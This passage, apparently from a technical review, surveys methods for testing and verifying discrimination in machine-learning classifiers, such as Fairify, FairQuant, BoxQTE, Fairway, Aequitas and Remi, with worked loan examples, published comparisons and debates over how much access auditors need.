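PyCT, the older tool on which PyFair is based, starts from one real applicant at a time. It found violations in 23 of Fairify's 25 networks, while Fairify found them in 19. But Fairify had half an hour per network in this comparison, and PyCT sometimes ran for more than ten hours. When Biswas and Rajan gave Fairify more time, it found violations in three of the five networks where only PyCT had found one.

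Only Fairify found a violation in the credit network with 24 neurons. PyCT started from 1,500 applicants and ran for more than 14 hours without finding one. Both tools use a solver, so the difference is probably in where they search. Fairify covered the whole input space, and the violations occurred in only two small parts of it.

In these experiments, repeated random sampling from the records gave a discrimination rate of 0% for six of the 25 networks, but Fairify or PyCT found a violation in five of those six.

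Retraining had a similar limit. Adding cases found by ADF to the training data reduced one census network's sampled discrimination rate from 9.3% to 2.6%, and adding cases found by EIDIG reduced it to about 1%. PyFair still found a violation in every retrained network. A reduction to 1% may matter a great deal to applicants, but a developer can't claim that the fault is gone.

### Bounding the share of violations in a network

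If nearly every network has at least one violation, finding one isn't very informative. *FairQuant* (2024) describes a method that also calculates the percentages of a network's inputs that are certainly fair and certainly unfair.

FairQuant computes bounds on the network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. These bounds are *sound*, meaning the true outputs always lie within them, but they may be wider than necessary. If the bounds show that both versions of every applicant in the region get the same decision, the region is fair. If they show that the two decisions always differ, every applicant in the region is a discriminatory instance. Otherwise, FairQuant divides the region and tries again, using a backward pass through the network to improve accuracy.

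Applied to the two-neuron network, the idea gives these results:

| Savings | Years | Green score | Purple score | Result | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 9 | −2.9 to −0.1 | −2.9 to −1.1 | fair | 50% |
| 8 to 9 | 0 to 9 | 2.1 to 4.9 | 0.1 to 2.9 | fair | 20% |
| 5 to 7 | 0 to 9 | −0.9 to 2.9 | −2.9 to 0.9 | undecided | 30% |

At this point, the discriminatory share could be anywhere from 0 to 30%. Dividing the undecided region by savings shows that bracket 6 is entirely unfair, because green applicants there score at least 0.1 and purple ones at most −0.1. This raises the lower bound to 10%. Dividing brackets 5 and 7 at five years in the job shows that half of each is unfair, so the exact share is 20%.

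A tester can stop FairQuant at any time and still have correct bounds, which is much more useful than a timeout in Fairify. In experiments with networks trained on four common fairness datasets, FairQuant was faster and more accurate than earlier verification methods. How narrow the bounds become depends on the network. If the regions of fair and unfair inputs are finely mixed, FairQuant has to divide the input space a very large number of times.

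### Counting boxes in tree ensembles

The input space of a tree ensemble, such as a random forest or boosted trees, is easier to divide because the model's output is constant within each region. Zhao and colleagues use this property in BoxQTE, which calculates the share of discriminatory inputs or gives upper and lower bounds on it.

A boosted ensemble adds up one value from each tree and approves if the total is above zero. Suppose a loan model has two trees:

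- The first gives −1 if savings are below 5, and +1 otherwise.
- The second gives +0.5 to green applicants. It gives purple ones −2 if they have less than five years in the job, and +0.5 otherwise.

Each combination of a path through the first tree and a path through the second defines a *box*, a range of values for each attribute. Two paths times three makes six boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same total. To find violations, BoxQTE looks for pairs of boxes that have opposite decisions and different races but overlap in savings and years. Here there is only one such pair. The model approves green applicants with savings of 5 or more, and rejects purple applicants with savings in that range and less than five years in the job.

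The next table goes through the boxes from largest to smallest. The last column gives the bounds on the discriminatory share after each box.

| Box | Share of inputs | Total | Discriminatory inputs in the box | Bounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green, savings 0–4 | 25% | −0.5 | none | 0 to 75% |
| green, savings 5–9 | 25% | 1.5 | half | 12.5% to 62.5% |
| purple, savings 0–4, years 0–4 | 12.5% | −3 | none | 12.5% to 50% |
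| purple, savings 0–4, years 5–9 | 12.5% | −0.5 | none | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| purple, savings 5–9, years 0–4 | 12.5% | −1 | all | 25% to 37.5% |
| purple, savings 5–9, years 5–9 | 12.5% | 1.5 | none | 25% |

The lower bound is the discriminatory share found so far. The upper bound assumes that every input BoxQTE hasn't examined is discriminatory:

discriminatory inputs found / all inputs ≤ discriminatory share ≤ 1 − (fair inputs found / all inputs)

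Users can restrict the count to confident decisions. A total of −0.5 corresponds to a confidence of 62%, so a threshold of 70% would exclude the first and fourth boxes. That would leave 62.5% of all inputs, including the 25% that are discriminatory, so the discriminatory share would be 40%. Leaving out uncertain decisions can therefore make a model look more discriminatory.

A larger ensemble has too many combinations to check them all. Fifty trees with eight leaves each have 8^50 combinations, or about 10^45. Most are empty because their paths require contradictory values, such as savings both below 3 and above 7. BoxQTE uses an SMT solver to find combinations that aren't empty, and then the boxes that conflict with each of them. It can examine many boxes in parallel and starts with the large ones because they narrow the bounds fastest. In one experiment, the bounds were 1.4 percentage points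 apart after 250 seconds, compared with 60.5 points when BoxQTE ignored the size of the boxes.

Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on boosted ensembles of 50 trees, each with up to three levels of splits. It answered all 25 of their fairness and robustness questions exactly, in 131 seconds on average. They also adapted FairQuant's method, which repeatedly divides regions, for tree ensembles. The best version answered nine of the 25 questions within ten minutes.

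Unlike Fairify, BoxQTE certified several complete models. It proved in less than a tenth of a second that changing race never affected the decisions of one census model, and did the same for gender. The short times suggest that these models hardly used the two attributes, if at all. For age, the discriminatory share was 0.36% in the census data and 8.2% in the bank marketing data. BoxQTE took only 27 seconds to calculate the 0.04% rate that a small random test would probably miss.

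The method works for both random forests and boosted trees, but models that choose between more than two outcomes sometimes need an extra approximation. The main obstacle is the size of the ensemble, because the number of boxes usually grows exponentially with it and the amount of computation depends on the number of pairs of boxes. For a forest with hundreds of deep trees, the bounds might still be 5% and 40% when time runs out. A random sample of a few thousand applicants would give a much narrower range, whatever the size of the model.

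## What training data and training code add

Gradients and proofs can show where a model treats applicants unequally, but not why. If a bank's model rejects purple applicants from the south with high savings, the cause could be loan officers' past decisions recorded in the training data, or a faulty cleaning step in the training code. The bank needs both the data and the code to find out which to correct.

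### Faults in the training data

Records of biased loan officers' decisions have *label bias*, which means something irrelevant to the decision influenced the recorded outcomes. A faulty cleaning step can cause *selection bias*, in which the way someone collected or filtered the records links a protected attribute to the outcome. For example, of 100 purple southerners with high savings, 80 may have repaid their loans and 20 defaulted, but a script that deletes every record with an empty field could leave only 5 who repaid and 15 who defaulted. Chen and colleagues add *feature bias*, their term for other attributes that act as proxies for a protected one.

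Selection bias can make a useless model look accurate. Chen and colleagues describe work by Mambreyan and colleagues on video datasets for training lie detectors. A larger share of the women's clips than the men's were labelled "lie". Mambreyan and colleagues built a detector that guessed only the speaker's sex and classified every woman as lying and every man as truthful. It did about as well as the best published detectors.

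Testers also count the records for each group. If a bank has records of only 20 purple southerners and 16 of them repaid, the 95% margin of error on that 80% rate is about 18 percentage points, so the model has little to learn from. Some testers also check whether every group has the same rate of favourable outcomes. This test relies on an assumption about how the world is or should be, and even accurate records of a real difference in repayment would fail it.

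In *Fairway*, Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020) deleted the protected attribute from five datasets and found almost no change in the gaps between groups. They looked for correlations between attributes, ruled these out as the cause and blamed unfair labels instead. Unfair labels can't be the whole explanation, because a model without sex among its inputs can produce a gap between the sexes only through other attributes. Some combination of those attributes must have carried information about sex, even if no single one correlated strongly with it.

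### Finding suspect labels with two models

To find unfair labels, Chakraborty and colleagues compare what a model learns from each group:

1. They split the training records by the protected attribute, for example into men and women.
2. They train a separate logistic regression on each half.
3. They run both models on every record.
4. They delete the records on which the two models disagree, and train the final model on the rest.

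This resembles a paired test, except that the tester switches the model instead of the applicant's sex. If the model trained on men approves a woman whom the model trained on women rejects, the bank may have held men and women to different standards.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Records deleted | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | sex | 6,178 | 12.6% |
| Census income | race | 2,315 | 4.7% |
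| Reoffending (COMPAS) | sex | 1,128 | 15.6% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | race | 724 | 10.0% |
| Heart disease | age | 32 | 10.8% |
| German credit | sex | 38 | 3.8% |
| Credit card default | sex | 505 | 1.7% |

Models trained on the remaining records had much smaller gaps between groups, with a slight loss of accuracy in some cases. But the method can't show that any particular label is wrong, because it never compares a record's label with anything. The two models can also disagree for reasons other than bias. The same blood pressure may mean different things in younger and older patients, and with only 297 people in the heart data, the models could differ by chance. The deleted records are better seen as a list for someone to check.

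### Testing the training code

Training code usually begins by preparing the data, and seemingly neutral choices in how to do this can affect fairness. If purple applicants leave the income field blank more often than others, deleting incomplete records removes a larger share of them, while filling the gaps with the average income gives many of them the same made-up value. Biswas and Rajan, the developers of Fairify, tested such choices by changing one preparation step at a time and keeping the rest of the program the same. According to Chen and colleagues, Biswas and Rajan found that some common steps introduced unfairness and others reduced it.

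The developer also chooses *hyperparameters*, settings that control how the model learns. For example, a decision tree whose groups must contain at least 50 records can't learn a separate rule for 30 purple southerners. It applies a larger group's rule to them instead, which could remove an unfair exception or create one.

The second half of Fairway searches for better hyperparameters for a logistic regression. It trains models with a few random settings and measures each model on records held back from training. It then fits decision trees that predict the results from the settings, tries the settings the trees rank highest, and adds the result to its data. The search ends after a fixed number of attempts fail to improve on the best result so far. The trees are surrogates, like those in verification-based testing, but they approximate the training program instead of the trained model.

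The search optimises for high recall, few false alarms, and small gaps between groups on two measures. *Recall* is the share of people with a favourable true outcome, such as a high income, whom the model correctly identifies. On its own, the search produced smaller gaps than the default settings did, but deleting suspect records usually reduced them more. The table shows the effect of combining the two.

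| Data and protected attribute | Recall before | Recall after | Gap in recall before | Gap in recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Census income, race | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Reoffending, sex | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| German credit, sex | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Chakraborty and colleagues write that when Fairway lowers recall, it does so by only 10% to 12%, but recall fell by 43% in the first row. Much of the improvement in that row must have come from identifying fewer high-earning men. Overall recall is an average over both sexes, so recall for men, the favoured group, was at least about 0.42 before the repair. Afterwards, overall recall was 0.24 and the gap between the sexes was 0.03, so recall for men can't have been much above 0.27. In the fourth row, the gap between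 races grew.

Access to the training code also lets a tester train the same model several times and check whether the discrimination recurs. A tester with only black-box access sees the result of one run, which may have been unusually good or bad. Steps after training can also affect fairness. Chen and colleagues cite work by Hooker and colleagues in which two methods of shrinking models to fit on small devices, removing weights and storing them less precisely, amplified gender bias in a model that classified hair colour.

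### Retraining on the cases that Aequitas finds

A developer with both the data and the code can try to repair a model with the test cases themselves. Udeshi and colleagues built this into Aequitas, which repeats these steps:

1. It picks discriminatory instances at random from those it has found. The first batch equals between 1% and 2% of the size of the training set.
2. It adds the batch to the original training data and trains a new model.
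3. It uses random inputs to estimate the share of discriminatory instances for the new model and the current one.
4. If the share has fallen, it keeps the new model and tries a batch about twice as large. Otherwise, it stops and returns the last model it kept.

Aequitas adds its cases to the training set in stages because they come from unusual parts of the input space. Thousands of them would make the training set less representative of real applicants.

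| Classifier | Discriminatory share before | Share after | Reduction | Cases added, relative to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.86% | 2.89% | 25.15% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary SVM | 0.33% | 0.12% | 63.54% | 26.9% |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 0.28% | 30.12% | 23.7% |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 6.68% | 24.48% | 32.4% |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 0.027% | 94.36% | 10.6% |
| Ensemble of two models | 7.73% | 6.06% | 21.58% | 28.3% |

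The average reduction was 43.2%, and retraining took less than an hour per model. Without the decision tree and the ordinary SVM, which both started below 0.5%, the average is about 25%. The random forest had one of the smallest relative reductions but the largest absolute one, at 2.2 percentage points. After retraining, gender still changed its decision for 6.68% of possible inputs.

Every case in a training set needs a label, and Udeshi and colleagues don't specify where the labels should come from. Paired tests don't require knowing the right decision, but retraining does. The first loan program rejected applicant 8, the purple southerner with high savings. If Aequitas adds her to the training set with the label "approve", the new model may learn to treat her like her green counterpart. With the label "deny", she becomes another example of the old pattern. The developer could also label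 both her and her green counterpart "deny", which would teach the model to treat the races equally by rejecting everyone like them.

Udeshi and colleagues suggest letting several classifiers vote on the label, but call labelling a separate problem beyond the scope of their work. Voting helps if the classifiers make different mistakes, but if they all learned from the same loan officers' decisions, the majority may well repeat the discrimination in those decisions.

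The procedure may not reduce discriminatory inputs, although the Aequitas paper says it "guarantees" a reduction. The loop can reject a worse model, but it may never find a better one. If the first batch doesn't help, Aequitas returns the original model unchanged. Step 3 also compares estimates, so if the old and new models are equally discriminatory, the new one will have the lower estimate about half the time, and Aequitas will keep it.

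The loop doesn't check accuracy either. A model that rejected everybody would have a discriminatory share of zero, so Aequitas would accept it as an improvement. Udeshi and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the retrained models, so we don't know whether retraining made them less accurate.

### Guardrails that leave the model unchanged

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Remi, a tool that changes a system's decisions without retraining it. Remi compares the decisions for many pairs of people, then fits a decision tree that predicts which pairs the system will treat unequally. It turns the tree's paths into rules and uses them as guardrails. When a new applicant matches a rule, the guardrail can block the automatic decision, change it, or pass the case to a human.

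One of their examples is a hiring program that considers only the rank of an applicant's college, where 1 is best, and years of experience. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. In the simulated population, members of one ethnic group attend colleges ranked five places lower than they otherwise would. The program hires an applicant with 13 years of experience from a college ranked 15th, since 13 − 15 = −2. If she belonged to that group, her college would rank 20th and the program would reject her, since 13 − 20 = −7.

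An ordinary paired test would find nothing here because ethnicity isn't an input. Remi changes the college rank along with ethnicity, as counterfactual fairness requires. Of 30,000 simulated applicants, 2,250 would have got a different decision with a different ethnicity. One of Remi's 97 rules covered 301 of these people, all with 12 to 15 years of experience and colleges ranked about 15th to 17th. Using the rules as guardrails reduced the number of discriminatory decisions from 2,250 to 2.

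That is close to a best case, because the simulation specifies exactly how ethnicity affects college rank, which a real employer would have to estimate. On neural networks, the guardrails removed 40% to 70% of discriminatory decisions, which was still better than the retraining methods in the comparison.

Guardrails suit a bank that buys its model from a supplier, because the bank only needs to query the model and control how its answers are used. But the model itself still discriminates, and the rules cover only the patterns that Remi found. The labelling problem also returns when a guardrail changes decisions, because someone must decide whether to approve or reject both versions of an applicant. Passing the case to a human helps only if the human would treat both versions alike.

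### How much access auditors need

Chen and colleagues surveyed 100 papers and found 53 black-box methods and 47 white-box ones. They consider the black-box majority reasonable because fairness tests often concern socially sensitive systems, and privacy or the law can prevent owners from disclosing how these systems work. The split describes research better than auditing practice, though. 49 of the papers include income prediction, for which public census data exist, so many researchers could choose how much access to assume. An outside auditor usually has to accept the access the company offers.

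Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Queries also can't show whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the filters around it. They offer little help with repairs, because the auditor can recommend training on the failures, but this may leave the underlying fault in place. Knowing how the developer built the system helps the auditor target tests. An auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group labelled the data, for instance, knows which biases to look for.

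In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google wrote that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They argue mainly that data and code can't establish how a particular model behaves. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the settings, and the same code produces a different model when the data changes. Evidence from queries comes from the model that people will actually face.

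They also see practical advantages in testing by query. Queries expose few trade secrets, and an auditor can use them to test situations that haven't yet arisen. The same test still works after the developer replaces the model, which makes standard audits possible. Repeating a test also takes less time than auditing a human hiring panel, whose members would need weeks to judge made-up applications and could hide their real preferences.

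Cen and Alur agree that black-box access isn't always enough, since it doesn't show what a developer intended or whether they followed good practice. Around 2017, Facebook weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify that weight.

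The two papers therefore disagree less about what black-box tests can do than about how much access to demand on top.

How much access an auditor gets may also depend on who bears the burden of proof. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, normally based on data from the tools' past use. Cen and Alur point out that if an auditor must presume a tool is fair until there is evidence otherwise, the employer benefits from handing over as little data as possible. An employer who had to prove the tool was fair would have a reason to share more. The law calls for "statistically significant" results but doesn't specify which presumption applies.

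### What auditors receive in practice

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how poor data affect an audit. They simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending among people on parole in Georgia and the other predicting public health insurance coverage in New York. They degraded the auditor's data in various ways and compared the estimated racial gap with the gap in the full data.

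| What the auditor receives | Effect on the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Counts of correct and incorrect predictions per group, with random noise added for privacy | usually accurate, unless the sample is small or the noise very strong |
| A sample of 1,000 people | wrong direction in over 10% of estimates when the true gap was 7 points |
| Records that lack an important attribute, which the auditor uses to query the model | large gaps look smaller |
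| Synthetic records that imitate the real ones | real gaps shrink, disappear or change direction |

The 10% figure may be too pessimistic, because the simulations resampled each small sample, which adds noise. The result for synthetic data is the most worrying, because companies and regulators promote such data as a way to protect privacy. One generator, PrivBayes, made both models look fair regardless of the true gap.

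Auditors often get even less. Zaccour and colleagues report that the Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud. The British government stopped using a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 after a court challenge but never released further information about it. Even limited data can be useful. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only counts of past decisions by group from a system that flagged possible fraud in childcare benefits, but those counts served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

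Owners have legitimate reasons to be cautious about sharing training data and code, because the records contain personal information and the training procedure may be a company's most valuable secret. Query access is easier to grant, but providers usually limit the number of queries. An auditor with 1,000 queries can test 500 pairs, and if none fails, the upper 95% confidence limit on the discriminatory share is still about 0.6%. A system may also answer auditors differently from ordinary users, so auditors need a way to confirm that they are testing the version in use.

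Casper and colleagues think owners can manage the risk of leaks. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that never releases the model's weights, or develop them on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. They could also work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that a company's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI developers regularly hire each other's researchers.

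## Comparing the tools' reported results

Published comparisons of SG and Themis seem to contradict each other, but they can both be right because they set different limits on the tools. In SG's original experiment, where each tool got about 1,000 tests, SG's hit rate was 4.7 times that of Themis. In a comparison from December 2025, where each tool got an hour, Themis found 2.6 times as many discriminatory instances as SG.

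### An hour instead of 1,000 tests

Zhao and colleagues later compared BoxQTE, which uses the model's own trees, with four black-box tools. They trained boosted tree ensembles on five datasets and ran every tool on ten combinations of dataset and protected attribute. In three of the ten, BoxQTE proved that changing the attribute never changed a decision, and the other tools correctly found no cases where it did. The table gives the number of cases found in the other seven combinations. BoxQTE stopped after sampling a million cases.

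| Data and protected attribute | Discriminatory share of inputs | BoxQTE | AFT | ExpGA | Themis | SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8.17% | 1,000,000 | 155,892 | 6,942 | 2,257 | 1,744 |
| Reoffending, race | 2.85% | 31,658 | 15,754 | 105 | 1,140 | 98 |
| German credit, gender | 2.19% | 999,997 | 142,362 | 45,311 | 2,455 | 649 |
| Reoffending, gender | 1.46% | 8,118 | 3,793 | 319 | 1,678 | 113 |
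| Census, age | 0.36% | 1,000,000 | 94,328 | 6,801 | 91 | 309 |
| Law school, race | 0.09% | 999,999 | 0 | 18,481 | 75 | 0 |
| German credit, age | 0.04% | 999,987 | 66 | 1,930 | 12 | 29 |

(Zhao and colleagues label the two race settings "age" in these results, but elsewhere they list only gender and race as protected attributes for those datasets.)

Themis found more cases than SG in five of the seven settings. SG found more in the other two, where fewer than 1% of inputs were discriminatory. This makes sense because the number of cases random testing finds is proportional to the share of inputs that are discriminatory, while a local search can use a single rare case to find others nearby. In the law school data, SG apparently never found a first case to search from.

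Dividing the Themis counts by the discriminatory share gives a rough estimate of how many inputs Themis tested in the hour. The estimate is 25,000 to 30,000 in the three tests for age and 110,000 to 115,000 in the two for gender, which has far fewer values to try.

SG is much slower because each test involves fitting a LIME tree and calling a solver. To match the 2,455 gender cases that Themis found in the German credit data, SG would have needed to finish a test every 0.44 seconds, even at the 30.3% hit rate of its original experiment.

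The tools were also tested on different models. SG's original experiment used only logistic regression models, and a local search that does well on those may do worse on tree ensembles, which can have many separate discriminatory regions.

### How averages and limits change the factor

A single experiment can produce very different headline figures. The factor of 4.7 is SG's average hit rate divided by that of Themis, across the 12 settings that Agarwal and colleagues tested. Dividing the hit rates separately for each setting gives a median factor of 3.9 and an average of 47. Most of the 47 comes from one setting in which Themis found a single case and SG found 462. The average also leaves out the bank marketing data, where Themis found nothing and the factor would be infinite.

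In the 2025 comparison, AFT found 5.2 times as many cases as ExpGA on average, but 72% of AFT's cases came from two settings. ExpGA found more in two others, including the law school data, where it found 18,481 cases and AFT found none. A tester who ran only AFT would have seen no sign that the law school model was unfair.

On average, BoxQTE found 12.2 times as many cases as AFT, 63.0 times as many as ExpGA, 653.6 times as many as Themis and 1,714.2 times as many as SG. These factors depend on the limit of a million cases. Once BoxQTE has located the discriminatory regions, it can draw a million cases from them in less than five seconds, so Zhao and colleagues could have chosen almost any limit. With a limit of 100,000, BoxQTE would have found only 1.3 times as many cases as AFT.

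BoxQTE's average time of 50.4 seconds is lowered by the three settings without discrimination, which took almost no time. The other seven averaged 72 seconds, and BoxQTE could run up to 17 tasks in parallel. It is still very fast, but a tester with only black-box access can't use it.

An exact method allows a better comparison because it shows what share of the discriminatory instances each tool found. For the reoffending data, BoxQTE's counts of 31,658 and 8,118 are far below the limit, so they probably include every such instance. If all the tools count instances in the same way, AFT found about half of them in each setting, Themis found 4% and 21%, and ExpGA and SG never found more than 4%.

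### What counts as one case

Tools can report the same discriminatory instance more than once, as Themis did before SG's developers changed Themis's code. Duplicates matter most when the input space is small. For example, if a model has 8,118 equally likely discriminatory instances and random testing produces 10,000 hits, it will find only about 5,750 different ones.

The number of discriminatory cases a tool reports also depends on whether it counts people or pairs. Du and Chen count both members of a discriminatory pair in their CausalFT experiments, so each pair adds two instances. The difference can be larger for attributes with many values. The census data contain 71 different ages, so one combination of unprotected attributes could count as one case or as 71.

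A list without duplicates can still be repetitive, for instance if its applicants differ only in an attribute that the model ignores. A simple measure of *diversity* is the average number of attributes in which two cases on the list differ. A list of applicants who differ only in their years in the job would score at most 1, however long it was.

Counts from different input schemas aren't comparable either. The datasets in the CausalFT experiments have between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ possible inputs. A list of 10,000 cases would cover about 0.1% of the smallest space and almost none of the largest.

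Even a dataset's name isn't enough to identify it. Agarwal and colleagues used two versions of the German credit data, the original with 1,000 records and a modified one with 600 that came with Themis. When they tested for gender discrimination with Themis, 16.6% of inputs were discriminatory for the model trained on the original data and 7.4% for the model trained on the modified data. A tool's name can also refer to more than one version. In their experiments with Remi, which puts guardrails around a model, Akash and colleagues used a version of Themis written by the developers of AFT, and speed depends heavily on the implementation.

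Most comparisons reuse a few old datasets. The census data are from 1994, the law school data are from the 1990s, and the reoffending data are from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014. Tools that developers have refined on these datasets for years may do less well on a bank's current applicants.

### Measuring severity

A count treats all failures alike, whether switching race lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 51% to 49% or from 95% to 5%. Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, measure how large the difference can get. For each person, they calculate

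gap = probability of a favourable outcome with the protected attribute switched − probability with its actual value.

A positive gap means that the person's group puts them at a disadvantage. The average gap measures typical discrimination. The new measure, *extreme counterfactual discrimination*, focuses on the largest gaps. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate things such as how high a river will rise in a once-in-a-century flood.

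The method starts with real records from one group and calculates their gaps. It then checks whether the largest gaps are regular enough to extrapolate from. For every *k* from 10 to 50, the standard deviation of the *k* largest gaps, divided by their mean, must be less than 1 + 1/(4*k*). If the records fail this check, a generative model adds realistic synthetic ones until they pass. Finally, the method fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest gaps in each group. The score is the expected extreme for the disadvantaged group minus that for the favoured one.

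For a neural network trained on the census data, the average gaps for black and white people differed by 0.07, but the expected extremes, 0.28 and 0.15, differed by 0.13. Under the fitted distributions, the largest gap among the next 1,000 people in each group would be about 0.42 for black people and 0.14 for white people. A paired test on decisions could miss even the 0.42 gap, because a probability that rises from 55% to 97% leaves the decision unchanged.

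Monjezi and colleagues then retrained the network with a common method for reducing group differences. A measure of the average difference between the groups fell from 0.05 to 0.02, but the worst case expected among 2,000 people rose from 0.47 to 0.81 for black people and from 0.16 to 0.95 for white people. Across all their experiments, existing repair methods significantly increased worst-case discrimination in 35% of cases.

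The census example also shows a weakness in the score. After the repair, the expected extremes were 0.77 for black people and 0.84 for white people. The difference between them had shrunk, but both were much worse than before. A tester should therefore report each group's figure as well as the difference. The method also needs the model's probabilities and realistic records, and its predictions assume that future applicants will resemble those records.

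### Discrimination clusters

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures how many different answers a model gives for the same person across the possible combinations of protected values, with the unprotected attributes held fixed. It sorts the predicted probabilities into bands five percentage points wide, and a person whose predictions fall into *k* bands is *k-discriminant*.

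Two loan applicants show the difference between this measure and a paired test:

| Applicant | Approval probability under four combinations of race and sex | Decisions at a 50% cut-off | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46%, 47%, 52%, 53% | 2 denials, 2 approvals | 2 |
| B | 12%, 33%, 58%, 91% | 2 denials, 2 approvals | 4 |

Both applicants fail a paired test, but the model's treatment of B is much more erratic. Akash and colleagues use *k* to decide which cases a developer should examine first. Their tool, HyFair, finds a violation with a solver and then searches at random for people with a higher *k*. HyFair found an average of 2,245 discriminatory cases in one census network with 90 combinations of protected values, but an average of only 3.8 reached the maximum *k* of 19.

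However, *k* doesn't measure the size of the gap. An applicant whose chance of approval is 1% as purple and 99% as green has a *k* of 2, the same as applicant A. With only two protected values, *k* can't exceed 2. The measure is most useful when several protected attributes with many values can change together, and when it is read together with the largest gap.

The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking of datasets. In the experiments with FairLint-DL, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari trained the same kind of small network on three datasets:

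| Data | Applicants classed as discriminatory | Applicants for whom the lowest probability is below 80% of the highest | Overall score out of 100 (higher is fairer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 96.0% | 69.8% | 41 |
| German credit | 100.0% | 3.5% | 46 |
| Bank marketing | 51.6% | 42.2% | 75 |

The German credit data rank worst in the first column, best in the second and in the middle in the third. The first column is the entropy measure, which can be high because of uncertainty rather than discrimination. The overall score combines five penalties with fixed weights, so it partly reflects its designers' views about which penalties matter most.

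### Do the rankings hold under other conditions?

Independent replications are hard to find. Most comparisons come from the developers of a new tool, who also choose the datasets, the time limit and the settings for competing tools. *Contexts Matter* (Du and Chen, 2024) is an exception. It compared three tools built by other teams, Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG, and examined whether the results depend on how the tested model was trained.

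Du and Chen first reviewed 53 papers on fairness testing. In 41 of them, the experiments covered only one set of hyperparameters, one level of selection bias and one level of label bias, usually because the researchers assumed that someone had already tuned the model and removed the biases. Du and Chen then varied each of these three factors in ten ways on 12 datasets, let each tool generate 1,000 inputs, and repeated every experiment 30 times.

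The hit rate differed significantly between the ten settings in all 180 comparisons. The tools ranked better than under ideal conditions in 64% of cases when labels were biased, but in only 42% when hyperparameters were poorly tuned. A tool can therefore look better simply because its developers tested it on a more biased model.

It is less clear that the order of the tools changes. Du and Chen's main example, from a diabetes dataset, concerns how thoroughly the tools exercised the network, not how much discrimination they found. When they ranked the tools by hit rate, EIDIG was first or tied for first in every condition on the census, bank marketing, credit card and reoffending data. On the German credit data, however, EIDIG had the best average rank under ideal conditions (2.2, compared with 2.6 for ADF and 2.8 for Aequitas) but the worst with biased labels (2.8, compared with 2.2 for the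 other two).

The study also gives a reason to distrust some *test adequacy* measures, which testers use to decide when they have tested enough. Two that measure how often neurons go beyond their usual range of activity tended to be misleading. For measures of how different the test inputs are from what the network has seen before, higher values usually went with a higher hit rate.

Even tools that use solvers can report conflicting results. HyFair found more violations than Fairify in 17 of 20 neural networks and usually found its first one sooner. Akash and colleagues noticed that Fairify's solver tended to return cases from the same region, while HyFair's returned cases from different regions, which may partly explain the difference.

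Fairify found violations in two networks trained on the bank marketing data, but HyFair found none in either, and Akash and colleagues treat both as proven fair. In one of the networks, Fairify found 8.4 violations per run on average, and the predictions for a single person fell into as many as five bands. These results can't both be right if the tools tested the same network with the same permitted inputs and the same definition of discrimination. Running the network on one of Fairify's input pairs would show whether that violation is real.

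### Why few practitioners use these tools

The interviews by de Souza Santos and colleagues suggest that better search methods alone wouldn't change practice. The 22 practitioners mostly tried different inputs, looked at the results and adjusted the model. One project involved changing people's shirts, positions and hands in images to see whether the system still worked. Other practitioners compared accuracy and similar measures or ran A/B tests. The specialised tools they described were mainly generative models for producing more varied data, not test generators such as Themis.

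This is partly because Themis, Aequitas and SG are designed for tables of attributes, while the four projects involved sign language translation, simulations for the energy industry, language models for education, and face recognition. A sign language video, for example, has no field for race that a tester could change. Data scientists and programmers also did most of the checking, with little involvement from professional testers.

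*From Literature to Practice* (Nguyen, 2024) examined the installation, interfaces, documentation and update frequency of 41 fairness testing tools. Most were difficult to use, poorly documented and hard to configure, so a bank's testing team may be unable to run them and compare their hit rates.

*Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) presents a chatbot that helps testers plan their work. A tester describes a system or uploads a test plan, and the chatbot uses a language model and a collection of research papers to suggest possible biases, point out gaps in the plan or propose things to explore. For a sign language translator, it identified a lack of tests with older signers or different signing speeds. For an app that controls a "smart lipstick", it recommended testing different skin tones and lighting conditions.

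Bita covers the first step of testing, deciding what to test, which Themis and Aequitas leave to the user. But it doesn't run paired tests, and Johnson and colleagues tried it only in simulated scenarios. There is no evidence yet that testers who use it find more discrimination.

FairLint-DL makes measurement easier by adding fairness checks to a popular code editor. A developer can right-click on a data file, choose the protected attributes and get a report. The first run takes about a minute and a half, and later runs take about 12 seconds. However, the tool tests a small network that it trains on the data, not the model the developer plans to use. The results can serve as an early warning about the data, but Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari caution that they may not apply to the final model.

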